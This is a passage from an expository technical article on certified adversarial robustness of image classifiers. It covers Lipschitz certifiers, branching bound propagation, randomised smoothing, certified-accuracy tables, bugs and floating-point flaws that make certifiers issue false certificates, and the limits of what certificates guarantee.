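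This is the exact Euclidean robustness radius, but with more layers the bound is usually loose. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The two layers together leave positive inputs unchanged, yet the product of their operator norms is 100. In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) mention the criticism that such products are too pessimistic to be useful. They also give a version with a single constant L for the whole list of scores, which certifies a radius of only m(x)/(2L) because the winning score may fall while a rival's rises.

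A Lipschitz certifier abstains at every tie and at many robust inputs for which L is too large. It therefore only has to confirm strict inequalities, never decide the borderline cases that the non-computability proofs rely on.

### Bound propagation and branching

Interval bound propagation applies to perturbations limited by the largest change to any pixel. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take, computes a range for every neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it has a lower bound on the margin. This bound is often too low because the method assumes each neuron can reach its worst value independently of the others.

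Branching reduces this error by splitting the box of permitted inputs into smaller pieces. For the network above and a radius of 0.25, x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The table splits only the range of x₂.

| Range of x₂ | Largest h₁ | Largest h₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
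| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The bound for the whole box is negative, so it is inconclusive. After one split, the upper half is certified but the lower half is not. Splitting the lower half gives two positive bounds, so the network is robust on the whole box.

Modern verifiers use tighter bounds than intervals and often split on whether a neuron is active. If they split on every neuron, they check the activation patterns one by one, so in exact arithmetic the search always finishes. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the verifier can read the weights exactly. But the number of cases can double with each neuron, as one might expect for a coNP-complete problem, so verifiers abstain if they reach a time limit.

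How quickly a verifier succeeds depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255. This network withstood AutoAttack on 72.41% of the test images, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten within its limit of 1,000 seconds. They then trained a second network of the same architecture to imitate the first on perturbed images and to have good interval bounds. It withstood AutoAttack on 68.39% of the images, and the verifier certified 65.08%. For the remaining 3.3%, neither the attack nor the proof succeeded. The second network was less accurate on unperturbed images, at 79.21% compared with 88.67% for the first.

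### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a "smoothed" one, which outputs whichever label the original gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. A small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the frequencies of the labels change slowly. Suppose the most frequent label has probability at least p and every other label has probability at most q. No perturbation of Euclidean length below

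r = (σ/2)·(Φ^(−1)(p) − Φ^(−1)(q))

then changes the smoothed label, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recall. Here Φ^(−1)(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

The certifier cannot calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so it runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and computes confidence bounds for p and q. If the bounds are correct, no perturbation shorter than r succeeds. But because the noise is random, the certificate is false with some small probability, such as 0.1%, which does not depend on the attacker's skill. At that rate, certifying 10,000 images may produce up to ten false certificates on average.

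Sampling also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower bound on p at this confidence level is only 0.99993. For σ = 0.25, this gives a certified radius of 0.95, and a hundred times as many copies would raise it only to 1.21.

When the bounds for p and q overlap, the certifier abstains. The closer the two probabilities are, the more samples it needs to tell them apart, and no number of samples is enough if they are equal. Smoothing therefore leaves borderline cases undecided, as the other methods do. Its certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. A program that estimates the smoothed label from new samples may occasionally output a label other than the certified one.

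According to Cullen and colleagues, smoothing works with almost any network. Lipschitz certifiers can be ten times faster, but they support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii. Bound propagation requires changes to training and a lot of memory.

### Certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a certifier declares robust.

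| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | maximum, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST | maximum, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | maximum, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
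| MNIST | Euclidean, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | Tobler and colleagues |
| Fashion MNIST | Euclidean, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | Tobler and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | Tobler and colleagues |

The figures from Melis and colleagues are the highest in their comparison of ReLU networks. SortNet, a specialised architecture without ReLU, reaches 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, far below the 75.28% that the most robust model in Bunzel's catalogue achieves under AutoAttack at the same radius. Part of the difference must come from accuracy on unperturbed images, since SortNet labels only 54.84% of them correctly. Tobler and colleagues used simple networks without convolutions. For more advanced networks, they cite a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141, from an unverified certifier.

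The two MNIST rows with radius 0.3 describe very different guarantees. The maximum-norm certificate allows every pixel to change by up to 76 of the 255 grey levels. A Euclidean certificate of radius r guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only r/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For MNIST at 0.3 this is 0.011, or less than three grey levels, and for CIFAR-10 at 0.141 it is less than one grey level. A maximum-norm certificate of radius 0.3 also guarantees a Euclidean radius of 0.3, because a change of Euclidean length 0.3 never changes any pixel by more than 0.3.

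### Errors in a certifier's code

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that issues it. Tobler and colleagues found three separate reasons why a Lipschitz certifier published by Klas Leino and colleagues could declare fragile classifiers robust.

One was a mistake in computing operator norms. The program repeatedly multiplied a vector by a matrix and its transpose, then divided the result by its length to rescale it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it first added 10^(−9) to the length. If the length was 10^(−10), the rescaled vector had length 1/11 instead of 1, and the error grew with each repetition. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius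 of 1.58, but attacks at this radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images.

The program also mishandled ties. When looking for the strongest rival, it ignored every class whose score equalled the winner's. If all scores were equal, it found no rival and certified the label at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find these inputs by gradient descent.

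The remaining fault came from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10^(−38), close to the smallest numbers in the 32-bit format, the program computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 instead of a tiny positive number and certified everything. The other two mistakes would have produced false certificates even in exact arithmetic.

Tobler and colleagues replaced the program with one written in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. The new program computes with fractions, so it does not round unpredictably. It also approximates operator norms from above, whereas the usual method approaches them from below. For a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 4, the operator norm is 4. The usual method stays at 3 if it starts with a vector along the first coordinate. The new program starts with the square root of the sum of the squared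 entries, which is 5, and improves it to 4.29, then 4.05, always staying above 4.

The verified program's certified accuracy on MNIST was only 0.01 percentage points lower than the unverified program's. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, but this happens only once per network. Certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms, and it does not cover networks with constant terms (biases).

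### Networks that round

The verified certifier treats the network as a function of real numbers, but the running network rounds its results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the slack in Lipschitz bounds was not enough to absorb this rounding for the three networks from the earlier work. When the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, perturbations within the certified radius changed the labels of some certified inputs near the decision boundary. These radii were between about 4·10^(−8) and 2·10^(−6), far too small to matter in practice. For ordinary test images at the usual radii, a search among 8-bit images found no false certificates.

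That changed when Murray altered the weights as an attacker might. He added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers, the two changes nearly cancel, and constants do not affect the Lipschitz bound. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so 0.35 and 0.40 both become 1,000,000.375 when the constant is added, and they remain equal after it is subtracted.

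The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the running network labelled differently. With larger constants, he refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. A better search might refute more certificates.

Rounding can change a score by a fixed step between two arbitrarily close inputs, so a larger L would not solve the problem. Murray's new certifier instead requires the margin to exceed L·ε plus a bound on the effect of rounding anywhere in the ball. It also rules out numbers too large for the format. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where more precise measurements of the network recovered most of the loss. ERAN's GPUPoly,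 an existing verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image networks in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray developed his theory with the help of generative AI, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

A program's output depends on the order of operations as well as the rounding rule. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2^53 + 1. Reordering the sum as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. A verifier that uses intervals and the second order obtains the single value 1, which is the exact sum, but a program that uses the first order returns 0.

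In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce. They built networks with backdoors that detect the order or precision of the operations and change the network's behaviour in response. The backdoor does not affect the exact function, so verifying that function in exact arithmetic does not reveal it. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

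These attacks require control over the weights and knowledge of the system that will run the network. Murray's search on ordinary test images suggests that rounding is a much smaller danger for networks from a trusted source. Standard bounds on the rounding error of a sum hold for every order of addition, so a certifier like Murray's could in principle cover changes in that order. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding errors have a known bound.

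### Does a digital computer make everything decidable?

Storing all numbers on a fixed grid also removes much of the non-computability that Boche and colleagues find over the real numbers. Some of that non-computability arises when there are no gaps between the classes, which can happen when an added "none of the above" class fills the gaps between the others.

Training can fail even when a suitable network exists and is computable, because no algorithm can always find it from data. Boche and colleagues prove this for networks, including ReLU networks, with a fixed architecture and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. For every training algorithm and every number n, there is a network whose function the algorithm cannot recover exactly from any n examples the network produces.

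Matching the training values to within a tolerance is easier than exact recovery. An algorithm can try networks with fractional weights one after another until one fits, and this search ends because the data come from a network with the same architecture. This is consistent with the theorem on approximate minimisers, because in the six-point example with δ = 0 no network in the class fits the labels, so the search would run forever.

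With whole-number weights and data, the algorithm can also check whether a network reproduces every training value exactly, so the same search finds one that does. Classification also becomes computable if the inputs come from a bounded grid, but on an unbounded grid some problems can again be undecidable.

Despite the impossibility theorems, robustness is decidable on a digital machine for a fixed network with a fixed number format and inputs of limited size, because there are finitely many possible inputs. But there can be far too many to check one by one. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to eight grey levels, there are up to 17^3072, or about 10^3780, perturbed images. Branching avoids checking them individually, but α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on the adversarially trained networks.

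The rounded problem may also differ from the original one. Suppose the right label is 1 for measurements above 0.3 and 0 otherwise, but a program first rounds each measurement to the nearest tenth. Everything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3 and gets label 0, which is correct only for measurements up to 0.3. Checking whether rounding caused a wrong label therefore means solving the original problem, which no algorithm can do for every measurement. Boche and colleagues prove a general version for every non-computable function: below some tolerance, no algorithm can determine for every input whether rounding it first gives an accurate value. A finer grid makes the errors smaller or rarer, but an algorithm still can't always determine whether one occurred.

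### Certified labels can be wrong

Even a correct certificate for the program that runs guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness therefore does not yet imply security. Smoothing would certify even a classifier that gives every input the same label.

Tobler and colleagues' certifier declared 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images robust, but only 35.95% of the test images were both certified and labelled correctly. About 22% of the certified labels were therefore wrong without any attack, compared with about 5% for Fashion MNIST and 0.4% for MNIST. Researchers can leave these cases out of certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, but users of a deployed system don't know them.

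An adversarial image can also have a certificate, if the attacker has moved it far enough past the decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues correctly conclude that a certificate provides no information about whether someone has attacked the input. This matters less if the attacker can change the image by at most ε. The original image then lies within ε of the one the system received, so a certificate at radius ε guarantees that both get the same label, even if an attack occurred.

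Real attackers, however, need not respect this limit. They can rotate or shift a picture, which may change many pixels by a large amount while leaving the content obvious to a person. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend disclosing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They also worry more broadly about "security theater", where a user who sees the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They accept that any certified improvement still makes a model safer, but think misplaced confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about people's behaviour mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees. Their argument is a good reason to state the norm, the radius and the share of wrong certified labels alongside every certificate, but it is weak evidence that systems would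 be safer without certificates.
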